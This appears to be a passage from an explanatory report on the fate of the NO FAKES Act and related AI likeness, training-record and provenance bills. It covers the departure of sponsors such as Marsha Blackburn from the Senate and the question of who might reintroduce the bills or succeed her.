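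The sponsors could instead try to add the NO FAKES Act to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, such as one funding the government. That would make the act harder for one senator to remove, but the House would also have to accept it. In early December, the sponsors had about four weeks left.

### Blackburn's departure from the Senate

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November, beating Memphis City Council Democrat Jerri Green by 45.5% to 43%, according to Skinner's *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026). She must resign from the Senate to take office (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). In *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, Motycka expected her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027.

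The bills face an earlier deadline because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. A senator can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number and have to go through committee again. Blackburn could reintroduce the NO FAKES Act in her last two weeks as a senator, but she would probably leave office before any committee considered it.

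The bill is also losing other experienced sponsors. Klobuchar won the election for governor of Minnesota, and Thom Tillis did not run for another term. Of the four senators who released the first draft in 2023, only Coons would remain. Their departures matter less because he was already the lead sponsor. He would need a new Republican partner, and several of the bill's Republican cosponsors, including Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, have terms that last until 2029.

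The other titles depend on different people:

| Title of the draft | Separate bill in the 119th Congress | Senators who could reintroduce it |
|---|---|---|
| XII, voice and likeness | S. 4591 | Coons, with Britt, Lankford or another cosponsor |
| XIII, subpoenas for training records | S. 2455 | Welch, with Hawley or Adam Schiff |
| XIV, provenance labels and consent | S. 1396 | Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich |
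| XV, no fair use for AI training | None known | No obvious sponsor |

The TRAIN Act is in a fairly strong position because its lead sponsor is staying in the Senate and Hawley could replace Blackburn as its main Republican supporter. The COPIED Act would need a new Republican sponsor, because Blackburn was the only Republican among its three original sponsors. Title XV needs a senator willing to adopt it. Any senator could copy its text from the draft, but a Republican who did so would go against Trump's advice.

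Blackburn will probably choose her own successor in the Senate. A Tennessee governor fills a vacant Senate seat by appointment, and Blackburn has said she will not resign from the Senate until she is sworn in as governor, according to *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (Bacallao, 2026). If she resigned earlier, the current governor, Bill Lee, could make the appointment. Her appointee would serve until the November 2028 election.

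By early November, Skinner's list of possible successors included Representative Tim Burchett, former prison company executive Damon Hininger and former Knox County mayor Glenn Jacobs. Blackburn could choose someone who supported her creator bills, but that person would not automatically inherit her seats on the Judiciary and Commerce committees, which handle those bills. Tennessee's other senator, Republican Bill Hagerty, also cosponsored S. 4591, so Nashville's music industry already had a second contact in the Senate.
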